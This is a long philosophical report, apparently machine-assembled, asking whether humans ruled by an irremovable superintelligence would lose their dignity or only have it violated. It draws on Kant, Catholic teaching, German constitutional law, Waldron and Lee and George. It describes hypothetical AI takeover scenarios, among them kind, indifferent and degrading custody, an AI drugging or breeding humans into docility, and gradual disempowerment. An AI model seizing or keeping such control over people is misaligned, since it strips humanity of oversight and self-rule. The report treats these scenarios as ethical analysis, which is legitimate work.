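# Whether humans ruled by a superintelligence would lose their dignity or only have it violated

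## What custody under a superintelligence would be, and what "dignity" means

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every kind of thinking. Much of the worry about building one is about human extinction, but people might also survive and live under its power. They might eat, work, marry and bring up children, but the AI could override any of their decisions, and they would have no way to remove it. Would these people have lost their dignity, or would they still have all of it but be denied the treatment it entitles them to? Existing accounts of dignity support both answers. The disagreement is partly real and partly a result of the word having several meanings.

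### Custody and its four test cases

In this report, custody means that humans survive but a superintelligence can override any human decision, and humans can neither remove nor check it. The definition depends on the AI's power, whether or not the AI uses it, so an AI that has never overruled a parliament still holds people in custody if it could do so and nobody could stop it. A society that leaves driving, surgery and most of its research to machines is not in custody as long as people can take those jobs back.

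The definition of custody doesn't depend on how it came about, because every route ends with an AI that nobody can remove. The familiar route is a sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower one, in which AI replaces human labour and thinking across the economy, culture and the state, and people's means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, weaken along the way. People could also hand power over on purpose. The route presumably matters for blame, since someone who gave up a vote has a different complaint from someone whose vote the AI stole.

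Lives in custody could differ enormously, and an account of dignity that works for one may fail for another. Four cases show the range.

- *Kind custody.* People are healthy, safe and free in daily life, but only because the AI allows it. They choose their jobs and hold elections, and every result stands until the AI prefers otherwise.
- *Indifferent custody.* The AI keeps people alive as a by-product of something else, or as a reserve it may one day need, much as a seed bank keeps barley. It has no regard for them and no contempt either.
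- *Degrading custody.* The AI keeps people in squalor, puts them on display or treats them as inferior.
- *Mind-altering custody.* The AI changes human minds, by drugs, surgery or breeding, until people can no longer reason or choose for themselves. They may be perfectly content.

An actual custody could mix these types or shift from one to another. People in kind custody could do nothing to prevent such a shift.

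People have already publicly raised loss of dignity as a concern separate from extinction. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of AI, joined Prince Harry and Steve Bannon in calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The paragraph above this demand lists losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and then, as a separate item, potential human extinction. The institute evidently thought that living people could lose their dignity, but the statement does not define the term.

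By November 2026 the leaders of the AI companies were arguing about whether humanity should voluntarily hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had publicly opposed any such handover. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task. Axios, which had published the report, stood by it. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors", and the philosopher Robert Sparrow uses the same comparison to object to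 even a friendly superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a post of 30 November in which Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Some people who expect custody are resigned to it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and expects a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule everyone. He did not prefer that outcome, but he thought it "much better" than everyone dying. Whether dignity supports ranking custody above extinction depends on what dignity is.

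### Five meanings of "dignity"

For most of its history, the English word "dignity" meant high rank. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined it roughly that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, an unearned worth that all persons share was not an established meaning of the word until about 1830–1850. By 1948, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could refer to the "inherent dignity" of everyone in the human family without explaining the phrase. The older meanings stayed in use.

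Inner worth is the value or moral status that each human has simply by being human, or by being a person. Kant and Catholic teaching both understand dignity as inner worth, but on different grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* lists four formal features that this kind of dignity usually has in international law: every human person has it, it follows from being human, nobody has to do anything to acquire or keep it, and it takes priority when it conflicts with other considerations.

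Standing is a rank that people hold among equals, consisting of recognised rights and respectful treatment. In Jeremy Waldron's version, modern societies have given everyone the rank that only nobles once held. Unlike inner worth, standing depends on other people recognising it. Without that recognition, a person has at best a claim to standing.

Dignity can also mean bearing, as when people say that someone took bad news with dignity. Bearing covers composure under pressure and conduct that meets a person's own standards or those of others. It comes in degrees, and some people have very little of it. A person can lose it through their own actions, for example by getting drunk at a funeral.

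People live in a dignified condition when they get what their dignity calls for. For example, Article 23 of the Universal Declaration gives workers a right to pay that ensures them and their families "an existence worthy of human dignity". An employer who pays starvation wages denies workers that condition but does not reduce their worth.

Felt dignity is a person's own sense of their worth. It is a poor guide to the other kinds of dignity, since people can feel worthless despite having every right and comfort, or not feel worthless despite being treated abominably. In mind-altering custody, the AI could presumably set felt dignity at any level.

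(George Kateb uses a further word, stature, for the greatness he attributes to the human species in comparison with others. Stature belongs to humanity as a whole.)

Inner worth and standing both call for what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect in 1977. This means giving due weight to a fact about someone, such as their being a person, when deciding how to act. Esteem is different because people earn it. A judge may have no esteem for a defendant and still owe him full recognition respect.

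One response to all these meanings is to drop the word, as the bioethicist Ruth Macklin did in 2003. She wrote that dignity is a useless concept and means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. If she is right, people in custody have lost their autonomy and there is little more to say. That seems too quick, because people in kind custody and people in degrading custody have equally little control over their future, yet hardly anyone would call the two equal affronts to dignity. Macklin could reply that degrading treatment also fails to respect persons, but then we would have to ask what respect for persons requires, which raises most of the old questions about dignity again.

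Adam Etinson points out that many moral wrongs are not convincing examples of violations of human dignity. Even a slap in the face need not be one, though it is certainly an affront. An AI that maintained a dam so carelessly that it collapsed would do terrible harm, and perhaps wrong, without obviously violating anyone's dignity. So anyone who claims that custody violates dignity has to explain what about it does so, not just show that it is bad for people or even unjust.

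### Loss and violation

A person loses their dignity when they no longer have it, and has it violated when they still have it but are treated in a way that denies it. Both can't happen at the same time in the same sense of "dignity", because someone who has lost a dignity is no longer owed the treatment it requires. But people often lose dignity in one sense while having it violated in another.

Suppose that guards strip a prisoner naked in a prison yard while the other inmates watch. They wrong her because she still has her inner worth, which they cannot reduce. States that joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights accepted this in Article 10, which requires "respect for the inherent dignity of the human person" towards everyone deprived of liberty. The guards therefore violate her inner worth, but she doesn't lose it. She does lose her dignified condition, if only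 for an hour. Her bearing is partly up to her, and she may break down or stand straight and stare at the guards until they look away. Whether she loses felt dignity, and for how long, is a question of psychology, and the guards may be trying to make her lose it.

It is harder to say whether the prisoner has lost her standing or only had it violated. The guards are ignoring rights that the law still gives her, which looks like a violation. But if standing depends on how the people around her actually treat her, she has lost some of it.

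If one person says the guards took the prisoner's dignity and another says they could never take it, both may therefore be right, because they may mean different things by "dignity".

In the Vienna Declaration of 1993, governments made both claims in one sentence. They called torture one of the most atrocious violations of human dignity and said that its result "destroys the dignity" of the victims. Gilabert, in *Human Rights, Human Dignity, and Power*, finds this passage ambiguous and draws a distinction that does much to clarify it. He defines status-dignity as a moral standing that people have and that calls for certain respectful and helpful treatment, and condition-dignity as the state in which people actually receive that treatment.

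Humans have status-dignity because of certain general and more or less permanent features, such as reason and conscience. Because they have status-dignity, they have human rights, and other agents have duties towards them. When those agents fulfil the rights, people enjoy condition-dignity. A reviewer of Gilabert's later book, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses slavery to show why the distinction helps. People say that human dignity forbids slavery, which suggests that the slave has dignity, but they also say that slavery destroys human dignity, which suggests that the slave does not. On Gilabert's terms these claims do not contradict each other, because the slave has status-dignity but lacks condition-dignity.

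Status-dignity is a form of inner worth, and condition-dignity is another name for the dignified condition. Gilabert does not use "status" to mean social rank, and he contrasts human dignity with the dignity of a magistrate's office, which depends on a particular institution.

The distinction is easy to apply to indifferent and degrading custody. People in both keep their reason and conscience, so they keep their status-dignity. In degrading custody they have almost no condition-dignity, and in indifferent custody they have only as much as they happen to get. Kind custody is harder to judge, since people have food, safety and a good deal of freedom. But Gilabert includes power over the political process among the things people need for their human rights, and no one in custody has that power securely.

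Mind-altering custody is different because the AI attacks the features that ground status-dignity. If people lose enough of these features, they may lose their status-dignity as well as having it violated. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Gilabert offers only a provisional list of the features and never settles it. That gap may be tolerable for the rights of workers or voters, but whether people whose minds an AI has remade still have status-dignity depends on which features are on the list.

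### Inherent, inalienable, inviolable, indestructible

People who believe that dignity would survive custody tend to call it inherent, inalienable, inviolable or indestructible, often as if the words were interchangeable, but each means something different. Dignity is inherent if a person has it because of what they are, not because someone granted it. It is inalienable if its holder cannot sell, waive or forfeit it. It is inviolable, in the usual moral sense, if nobody is permitted to violate it, though people still can. It is indestructible if nothing can end it while the person lives. Reference works also differ in how they separate the terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains "inalienable" as meaning that dignity follows from being human, which is close to what other writers mean by "inherent".

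The differences matter as soon as someone proposes a handover. Suppose every adult on Earth votes to give a superintelligence all political power forever. If dignity is inalienable, the voters have given away their control but not their dignity, and they are still owed whatever treatment it called for before the vote. Their dignity could still be damaged, though, just as a stroke can destroy a person's memory even though nobody can sell theirs.

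Calling dignity "inherent" does not settle whether it can end. Many secular philosophers, including Waldron, have moved away from the word, partly because of its usual association with theology. For those who keep it, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion shows that the answer depends on why they think dignity is inherent. Someone who traces dignity to having a soul will probably hold that nothing can truly destroy it, though others may degrade it, while someone who traces it to the capacity for rational agency will probably accept that extreme trauma or a sharp blow to the head can end it. Mind-altering custody would deliberately do to a whole population what such a blow does to one person.

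## Dignity as inner worth that no ruler can take away

When its custody is kind, indifferent or degrading, the AI controls what happens to people but leaves their minds alone. The best argument that they would keep all their dignity is based on their inner worth. Kant, the Catholic Church and Germany's constitutional court all hold some version of this view. They disagree about where this worth comes from, but that matters little until an AI starts altering people's minds.

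### Kant on price, dignity and citizenship

Kant argued in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything in a community of rational beings has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it, and a dignity if nothing could. Skill and hard work have a market price, while wit and a lively imagination have what Kant called a fancy price, because people enjoy them without needing them. His examples of things with dignity are keeping promises and helping others on principle, since no amount of skill or wit makes up for their absence. He concluded that dignity belongs only to morality and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality.

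Kant grounded this dignity in autonomy, by which he meant the capacity to recognise the moral law through one's own reason and act on it. This is much narrower than running one's own life. A woman whose every plan the AI vetoes can still recognise that lying to her neighbour is wrong and decide to tell him the truth. Custody takes away people's control over their future, which is not what Kant meant by autonomy.

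Kant also thought that people keep their worth even when they behave badly. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he wrote that we may not refuse all respect even to a vicious man, although his deeds make him unworthy of it. He therefore rejected punishments such as quartering people, having dogs tear them apart or cutting off their noses and ears.

The same book describes a "dignity of a citizen", which everyone in a state has unless they lose it through their own crime. Kant held that the state may then keep the criminal alive as a tool for someone else's use. His owner may make him work and sell him, but not kill or maim him. Kant thought a man of honour would choose death over such servitude. The passage is hard to reconcile with Kant's ban on using people merely as means, but it shows how much he thought a person could lose and still be owed some respect as a human being.

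People in custody have committed no crime that would forfeit their citizenship, so on Kant's terms the AI has no right to treat them as convicts. Their consent would do little to give it that right. Kant held that nobody can enter this kind of servitude by contract, because only a person can make a contract and this one would end the signer's personhood. A population that voted itself into custody would be attempting something similar, since the AI could then do whatever it liked with them.

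Some scholars doubt that Kant believed in an inner value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oliver Sensen holds that Kant did not base the duty of respect on an absolute inner value or use "dignity" to name one. Sensen then has to explain why Kant wrote of "inner worth, that is, dignity", a phrase quoted in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity*. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, also prefers to speak of humanity's status rather than its value. In Kant's ethics, people may act only on principles that could hold for everyone in a certain group, and Bader thinks humanity has dignity because humanity is what makes someone a member of that group.

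This changes less than one might expect for people in custody, since hunger and captivity do not remove anyone from the group. But if respect rests on the agent's duty rather than the victim's value, much depends on whether a superintelligence has duties.

### Catholic teaching, old and new

*Dignitas Infinita* (2024), issued by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, distinguishes four kinds of dignity. Ontological dignity belongs to people simply because they exist and God wills, creates and loves them. Moral dignity depends on how they use their freedom, and someone who does great evil can lose it. Social dignity depends on living conditions, so extreme poverty can make a person's life undignified without reducing the person's worth. Existential dignity is close to felt dignity. Illness, addiction or a violent home can lead people to experience their lives as undignified,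 and some people who seem to lack nothing essential still struggle to live with peace or hope.

Pope Leo XIV drew the same distinction in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) between moral, social and existential dignity, which can diminish, and ontological dignity, which cannot. In Catholic terms, custody could therefore greatly diminish people's dignity, but not the ontological kind, which matters most.

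The Dicastery argues that if other people granted dignity on the basis of someone's gifts or qualities, they could also withdraw it, so dignity has to be "prior to any recognition". This is a good reason to want dignity to be secure, but it is weaker evidence that dignity is secure, because people want many things to be secure that are not. Believers can add the premise that God confers dignity in creating each person, and an AI presumably can't revoke what God confers. The Dicastery also holds that reason alone can recognise human dignity, but its argument about recognition isn't enough to show a non-believer that dignity is secure.

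Some earlier Christians thought that people could lose their dignity. Thomas Aquinas argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that a sinner falls away from human dignity into something like the condition of a beast, and that killing him can therefore be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dignity* attributes to Lotario dei Conti di Segni, who became Pope Innocent III, the compromise that humans can never lose the dignity of creation but can lose the dignity of salvation through sin. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides was closer to Aquinas. He identified the image of God with a highly developed intellect, and approved of capital punishment because he thought a criminal's deeds proved that the criminal was not in that image.

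The Dicastery now says that sin can wound and obscure dignity but cannot cancel the image of God in anyone, and it condemns the death penalty whatever the crime. Even on Aquinas's view, though, a ruler can't take dignity away directly, because nobody can commit another person's sins. An AI that wanted its subjects to lose their dignity would have to corrupt them, not just starve or cage them, and it might well be good at corrupting them.

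### The German formula

The German Basic Law of 1949 opens by declaring human dignity *unantastbar*, usually translated as "inviolable". Its drafters knew this would fail as a prediction. In the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (*Grosse Würde, kleine Münze*, 2001), the jurist Horst Dreier recalls that one member of the drafting committee called out that dignity *ought* to be inviolable. Dreier also finds some sense in the descriptive wording, because contempt for people's dignity leaves something in them untouched, so the persecuted, the outlawed and the tortured still have their dignity.

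Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to interpret a law against showing violence "in a manner which violates human dignity" after a Munich court used it to order the confiscation of a videocassette of the horror film *The Evil Dead*. According to the *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 20 October 1992* (1992), every person has dignity whatever their characteristics, accomplishments or social status, even if their physical or mental state prevents them from acting sensibly. People do not lose it by behaving in an undignified way. "No one can be deprived of it", but others can violate the right to respect that comes from it. This right rules out turning a person into a mere object of state action, or treating them in a way that calls into question their quality as a conscious subject.

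The judges watched the film and reversed both courts' orders. They held that a film violates human dignity if it encourages viewers to deny the respect that everyone is due, not merely if its violence is lurid. A film might do this by inviting viewers to see people as objects that anyone may mistreat at will.

In 2006 the Court repeated the formula when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. *Menschenwürde als staatskritische Absolutheitsregel* (2006) quotes the Court's key addition, that the claim to respect doesn't depend on how long someone is likely to live. The passengers would therefore still have their dignity even if they had only minutes left.

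Some German jurists had a narrower view. Günter Dürig, an influential post-war commentator on the Basic Law, wrote that having dignity means being a personality, and that a person matures into one by accepting responsibility to God, self and community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this allowed for "subhumans" whom the guarantee did not protect, in a constitution meant as an answer to the Nazis. The Court's formula excludes no one in this way, because it requires only that a person be human.

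### The argument applied to three kinds of custody

The three traditions support a common argument.

1. Each human has inner worth because of what they are. (Kant and Catholic teaching point to a rational and moral nature, and the Court simply to being human.)
2. If people have something because of what they are, they keep it for as long as they remain that.
3. Kind, indifferent and degrading custody change what people control, how they live and how the AI treats them, but not what they are.
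4. So people in these three conditions keep all of their inner worth.
5. Inner worth calls for respectful treatment, whether or not anyone provides it.
6. So if the AI withholds that treatment, it violates their dignity, and they do not lose it.

Steps 1 to 4 rule out a loss of dignity in all three conditions. Step 6 begins with an "if", so showing that a violation occurs also requires showing that the "if" clause is true.

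Degrading custody clearly violates human dignity. The Second Vatican Council listed subhuman living conditions, arbitrary imprisonment and slavery among the offences against it, and the Dicastery repeats the list. Degrading custody is also a violation under the German formula, because an AI that puts people on display is treating them as objects.

In indifferent custody, an AI that keeps people as a reserve gives them a price, in Kant's sense. It keeps them because they may be useful, and would get rid of them if something else were just as useful. Other people may survive only as a by-product of what the AI does. Suppose its power stations happen to warm a valley enough for a few thousand people to grow food there. The AI isn't using them at all, so it isn't using them merely as means. But Kant also required that we treat people as ends, and an AI that floods the valley without considering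 who lives there fails to do so, even if it has no contempt for them.

Kind custody is the hardest of the three. The Dicastery quotes John Paul II, who said in 1979 that it infringes people's dignity when they cannot exercise their right of participation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal scholar Oscar Schachter, who held that respect for dignity is incompatible with the coercive rule of one or a few over the many. Kind custody seems to fail both standards, although people in it hold elections and the AI may go for centuries without coercing anyone.

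The Dicastery also warns against reducing dignity to the ability to determine one's future independently of others. Catholics believe that everyone already lives under a power that humans can neither remove nor check, and they see no indignity in it, because God never violates human freedom. They could reasonably answer that a machine is not God and has no right to such a position, but then the problem is the AI's lack of a right to rule, and not just its power. The inner-worth view is therefore enough to show that nobody in kind custody loses their dignity, but showing that the AI violates it also requires a theory of who may rule whom.

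### What a violation does to someone whose worth it cannot reduce

If custody leaves people's inner worth exactly as it was, what do they have to complain about? Someone who takes a hammer to an indestructible statue does it no damage. (Martha Nussbaum raises a similar difficulty for the Stoics, who thought that misfortune could not touch human dignity.)

The usual reply is that someone can be wronged without losing any worth. Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, argue that slaves and murder victims lose none of their personal dignity, and that enslaving or killing them wrongs them precisely because it is at odds with that dignity. This seems right, because if enslaving a woman reduced her worth, her second year of slavery would wrong her less than her first.

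Debts work in much the same way. When a borrower refuses to pay, the lender has a grievance because he still has a claim to the money. People can even be wronged without being made worse off. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary wrongs her, even if she never finds out.

Most violations of dignity also do a lot of ordinary harm. People in degrading custody would be cold, ill and frightened, and their lives would go badly even though their worth stayed the same. Lee and George also describe a lesser dignity, which people have to the degree that they use and display the capacities that set humans apart. Slipping on a banana peel briefly reduces it, and losing one's independence or bodily privacy also reduces it. Custody could reduce this dignity a good deal, along with people's sense of their own worth.

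A violation of dignity can be serious without reducing anyone's inner worth. But inner worth can't explain by itself why degrading custody is worse than kind custody, because people have the same worth in both. We also need an account of how people with that worth should be treated, so that we can judge how far each kind of custody falls short. Nor should we take much comfort from the view, because if nobody can take away the dignity of people in cages, that is a reason to let them out.

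### The charge that inherent dignity is opaque

Another objection is that nobody can explain what this worth is. The philosopher Laura Valentini, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, calls the notion of inherent dignity "opaque" and so thinks it is uninformative to say that people have human rights because they have inherent dignity. Worse, she thinks, it draws debates about rights into metaphysics and away from the main political function of rights, constraining powerful actors. This objection has some force for custody, where people would have no constraints on a powerful actor and would need them more than ever.

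Other secular philosophers reject the idea that dignity is inherent for their own reasons. Stephen Darwall connects dignity with people's authority to make claims on each other and hold each other responsible, and on such views dignity exists only once people actually deal with one another. Suzy Killmister assumes that dignity is fragile and that people can even destroy it, which she takes as a reason to think it isn't inherent. She also thinks a theory of dignity should fit how people ordinarily talk, but ordinary talk doesn't clearly favour her view. Someone who says that prison destroyed her brother's dignity may be talking about his bearing or the state of his life, and might be appalled if told that he is now worth less.

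Valentini's charge is most damaging to accounts that treat dignity as inherent without specifying what it depends on. Kant names the capacity it depends on, but a surgeon could probably remove a capacity we can identify that clearly. The Catholic account avoids this weakness by grounding dignity in God's love, or in a rational nature that people have even when they cannot reason, but secular critics find these ideas the most obscure of all. Defenders of inner worth may therefore have to choose between a basis for dignity that is easy to understand and one that is hard to destroy.

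### When the AI changes minds

In mind-altering custody, step 3 of the argument fails or at least becomes doubtful, because the AI changes what people can do and perhaps what they are. If dignity rests on rational agency, the AI violates people's dignity by operating on them and leaves them without it.

If dignity depends on agency, then once the AI has destroyed people's agency, it can no longer violate their dignity, even if it puts them on show or breeds them for their looks. This is consistent, since a murderer can't murder the same person twice either. But unlike a murder victim, these people would still be eating, sleeping and perhaps feeling afraid. Someone who grounds dignity in agency can say that cruelty to them would be wrong for other reasons, as cruelty to a dog is, but few people would accept that answer about their own mother.

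An AI might not have to destroy many human capacities to take away people's dignity. As *Dignity and Respect* explains, philosophers disagree about whether the capacities that matter for Kant are theoretical, prudential or moral. An AI could leave people able to do arithmetic and plan a week's meals but unable to refuse an order on principle, and it would have reason to do so if it wanted useful and docile humans. Those people would have lost their dignity if it rests on moral capacities, but not if it rests on prudential ones.

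Lee and George try to avoid the loss altogether by grounding dignity in having a rational nature, which people have even when they cannot use their reason. Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights*, calls the underlying ability a radical capacity. An eighteen-year-old student who would first need eight or ten weeks of training may still truthfully say that she can run a marathon, because her body is such that she could come to do it. An injury might delay her without removing the capacity. Lee thinks infants have the capacity to reason in this same sense.

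Lee holds that an individual has rights only if that very individual has the property that grounds them. Lee therefore rejects the argument that belonging to a rational kind is enough to have rights, even for someone who personally has no capacity for reason. In Lee's opinion, a being with no radical capacity for reason would not be human.

In one passage, the Dicastery goes further and makes membership of the human species the only requirement for dignity. The three possible grounds give different results for infants, people with dementia and people the AI has altered.

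| Who has dignity? | If it rests on agency they can use now | If it rests on a rational nature (Lee and George) | If it rests on being human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A newborn infant | No | Yes | Yes |
| An adult with advanced dementia | No | Yes | Yes |
| An adult whom the AI keeps drugged | No | Yes | Yes |
| Descendants bred without reason | No | Depends on how the AI did it | Yes, while they still count as human |

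Hardly anyone would say that newborns lack dignity, so people who base dignity on agency tend to count potential agency as well. An infant will reason one day, and so will a drugged adult if the AI ever stops the drugs. This does not cover people with advanced dementia or people whose ability to reason the AI has permanently removed by surgery.

A defender of agency could argue that the first generation in mind-altering custody would still have a claim on the AI because of who they had been. Similarly, the choices a woman made about how to live before she developed dementia may still bind the people who look after her.

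Lee answers this with a thought experiment about a coma. A disease wipes out all of a patient's memories and skills, but he will wake up and slowly relearn everything. Killing him would obviously be wrong, and his past consciousness can't be the reason, since it has gone for good, so a person's right to life needn't depend on past consciousness. But Lee says the killing is wrong because it would take away the patient's rational future, and someone whose mind the AI has permanently destroyed has no such future. The example therefore supports the dignity of people under temporary sedation much better than that of people after irreversible surgery.

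Lee and George also have an argument that doesn't depend on recovery. Developed abilities come in degrees, so if dignity rested on them, cleverer people would have more of it, and any minimum would be arbitrary. They base dignity instead on a nature, which a being either has or lacks, so everyone who has it has equal dignity. John Rawls had already suggested a way round the problem of degrees. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, however close they are to the edge, and in the same way everyone above some minimum of moral capacity could have equal status. Lee and George can still fairly ask why the minimum should be in one place and not another, but a difference can be real without having an exact boundary, as with day and night.

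If Lee and George are right, drugs and surgery would not end the dignity of any victim who remained a human being. Lee holds that if a genetically human individual still has some part of a brain, we can't rule out recovery, perhaps through surgery that nobody has invented yet. He thinks even infants born without most of their brains have a capacity for reason that something is blocking. Total brain death ends that capacity, but in Lee's view it also ends the human being. Adults whom the AI had altered would therefore keep all their dignity, and the AI would be violating it for as long as it blocked their capacity for reason.

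Even if the humans it ruled were content, that would not excuse the AI. Lee points out that if rights came from desires, someone could take away a woman's right to life by brainwashing her until she no longer wanted her future.

Breeding is a much harder case for Lee. Suppose that over forty generations the AI edits out the genes that make conceptual thought possible, until no child could learn to reason in any environment. These descendants have lost nothing, since they never had the capacity. By Lee's test, a living being has a radical capacity if its own constitution disposes it to develop the ability in a suitable environment. Theirs does not, so they are not human and do not have human dignity. But suppose the AI had instead left the old genes in place and added one that halts the brain's development at age two. These descendants would have the capacity in a blocked form, and therefore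 full dignity.

It is hard to believe that so much depends on the AI's choice of method, since the two populations would behave alike and feel the same things. A geneticist could describe many defects as either a missing instruction or something that interferes with an instruction. A superintelligence could presumably give reason back to both populations, so the prospect of repair doesn't distinguish them. Lee would have to say that it was healing humans in one case and turning animals into humans in the other, and it is unclear what fact about the organisms would make that true.

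Grounding dignity in being human avoids this problem, at least for a long while. Dogs can still breed with wolves after thousands of years of domestication, so people whom an AI had bred for docility might remain human for at least as long. But it is hard to explain why species should matter so much. Lee and George do not treat it as the criterion, because they think that rational beings from another planet would also have full moral worth. The Dicastery can appeal to God's love for every human, and a secular defender might appeal to human love. Parents whose daughter will never speak do not seem mistaken to love her as much as they love her brother, and this is some evidence that she has the same worth. It is less clear whether the evidence extends to a whole population that an AI has bred to be like her, since nobody has yet had the chance to love them.

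If Lee's test is correct, an AI that bred the radical capacity for reason out of people would cause human extinction without killing anyone. It would wrong the last people with that capacity by using their bodies to produce another kind of animal in place of their children. The descendants could suffer, and the AI could be cruel to them, but it could not violate their dignity because they would never have had any.

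## Dignity as equal standing among people

Rank might explain why a cage is a greater affront than a comfortable house, which inner worth can't explain by itself. A duke whose captors make him sleep in a stable can complain about the insult to his rank as well as the cold. If everyone now has something like a duke's rank, everyone in the cage can make the same complaint. But rank depends on recognition by others, and it isn't clear that people could keep theirs under a ruler who doesn't recognise it.

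### Noble rank for everyone

Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, argues that modern societies became equal by giving everyone a high rank rather than abolishing rank. Following Gregory Vlastos, he compares the result to a caste society with a single, very high caste, where hitting a stranger is a little like hitting a prince. Chivalry might once have protected a captured knight, while common soldiers could expect abuse and probably death, but the Geneva Conventions now forbid "humiliating and degrading treatment" of any prisoner.

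One of Waldron's examples is a debt case from 1606. Officers stopped the Countess of Rutland's coach in London over a debt of a thousand pounds and held her for seven or eight days until she paid. The Star Chamber ruled the arrest unlawful, partly because of her dignity and partly because it presumed that a countess had enough property for creditors to seize instead. Commoners had no such protection then, but Waldron says that nobody may go to prison for debt today, so every debtor has the countess's privilege.

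Waldron thinks this rank is found mainly in law, and more in how courts and officials work than in statutes that mention dignity. Officials publish rules and rely on people to apply them to their own conduct. Standards such as "reasonable care" leave drivers and doctors to work out what to do. In a dispute, a tribunal hears both sides and has to answer their arguments with reasons. All this treats people as having intelligence and a point of view, unlike cows moved with a cattle prod or slaves in ancient Athens, whose evidence courts accepted only under torture.

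Waldron also distinguishes two sorts of legal status. Anyone might become a bankrupt, a soldier or a prisoner, and having one of these statuses doesn't make someone a different kind of person. Slaves and serfs, however, were classed as different kinds of person, usually for life. For Waldron, human dignity means that the law recognises only one kind of human person. He also mentions an older ranking that puts humans above beasts and below angels, which has supported human equality too, because everyone within a rank is equal. An AI would therefore end this part of human dignity if it made some humans overseers and the rest serfs, but not if it ruled all humans alike.

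### Free in law and chained in fact

Jeremy Bentham mocked people who declared that all men are born free and then complained that so many were born slaves. Waldron answers that a person can have the status of a free person while actually being held in chains. If a court frees an enslaved man but his former owner keeps him locked in a barn, he is legally free and physically captive, and the two facts don't contradict each other. "Dignity" can likewise mean both a rank that people have and the demand that others respect it.

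A theorist who treats dignity as a rank can argue that people keep it after conquest. An army that overruns a country and ignores its constitution has not repealed it. Waldron holds that a norm can exist because a legal system has proclaimed and published it, even if officials break it, and that if they break it furtively or with shame, that can be a sign that it exists. On this view, people in an AI's custody would keep their rank even if the AI ignored it, so the AI would violate their dignity without ending it.

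This works well for the first few years of custody but less well after that. The man in the barn is free because a court freed him and could still send someone to fetch him. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen held that laws stop being valid once their legal order is no longer effective on the whole. Nobody today has the standing of a Roman citizen, though it would be hard to say when anyone abolished it.

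Waldron also compares a legal system that falls short of its principles to someone who breaks a promise, since that person still made the promise. The comparison fits an AI that endorses human constitutions and then overrides them, as might happen in kind custody, but not an AI that never accepted human law.

He mentions a version that would last longer, in which people are free because their creator gave them that status. No conqueror could repeal that status, but this version makes dignity a matter of inner worth again and brings back the metaphysics that many rank theorists hoped to avoid.

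### Standing that people give each other

Killmister (2017), in *Dignity: Personal, Social, Human*, ties human dignity to social practice in general rather than to law in particular. People made the category "judge" and decided that everyone should rise when a judge comes in. She argues that they likewise made "human" a social category whose members are all owed respect. The category has the same boundary as the species, but only because people drew it there. A prosecutor who stays seated affronts the judge's dignity, but the judge is still a judge. Someone who treats a human being as less than human affronts human dignity in the same way.

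Killmister distinguishes an affront to dignity from damage to it. Someone damages a woman's dignity by making her break standards that she or her community thinks it shameful to break, for instance by forcing her to appear naked in public. Killmister's later book, *Contours of Dignity*, adds that dignity can also be destroyed. According to Rozeboom's (2021) review of the book, people destroy someone's dignity when they remove whatever made the relevant norms apply to that person. For human dignity, this would presumably mean expelling someone from the category "human".

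An AI could not do this just by having a low opinion of people, since its opinion is not part of the human practice. But Killmister accepts that some people have more power than others over what such categories mean, and an AI with humans in its custody would have more than anyone. It could run the schools in one valley so that the children grew up believing that the people in the next valley were not really human. If this worked, those neighbours would lose standing because of what other humans believed. Humans have done something close to this without an AI. Waldron quotes the Oxford philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who wrote in 1907 that the well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and black people would have to be sacrificed for the higher life of a much smaller number of whites.

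Jürgen Habermas sets a more demanding condition. In "The Concept of Human Dignity and the Realistic Utopia of Human Rights" (2010), he connects human dignity with the status of citizens who recognise each other as having equal and enforceable rights, in a constitutional order they have made themselves. The moral idea of equal respect doesn't depend on any state, but people can rely on it as a standing only if they belong to a political community. People ruled by a kind AI would have courts and ballots, but they would no longer make the constitutional order they lived under. For Habermas, they would seem to lose part of their standing as soon as the AI's rule began, even if it never intervened, though they would keep a moral claim to that standing.

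### Etinson's three pairs of crimes

Etinson (2020) reaches a similar view in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?* by asking which wrongs seem to violate human dignity. He describes three crimes and then changes their details.

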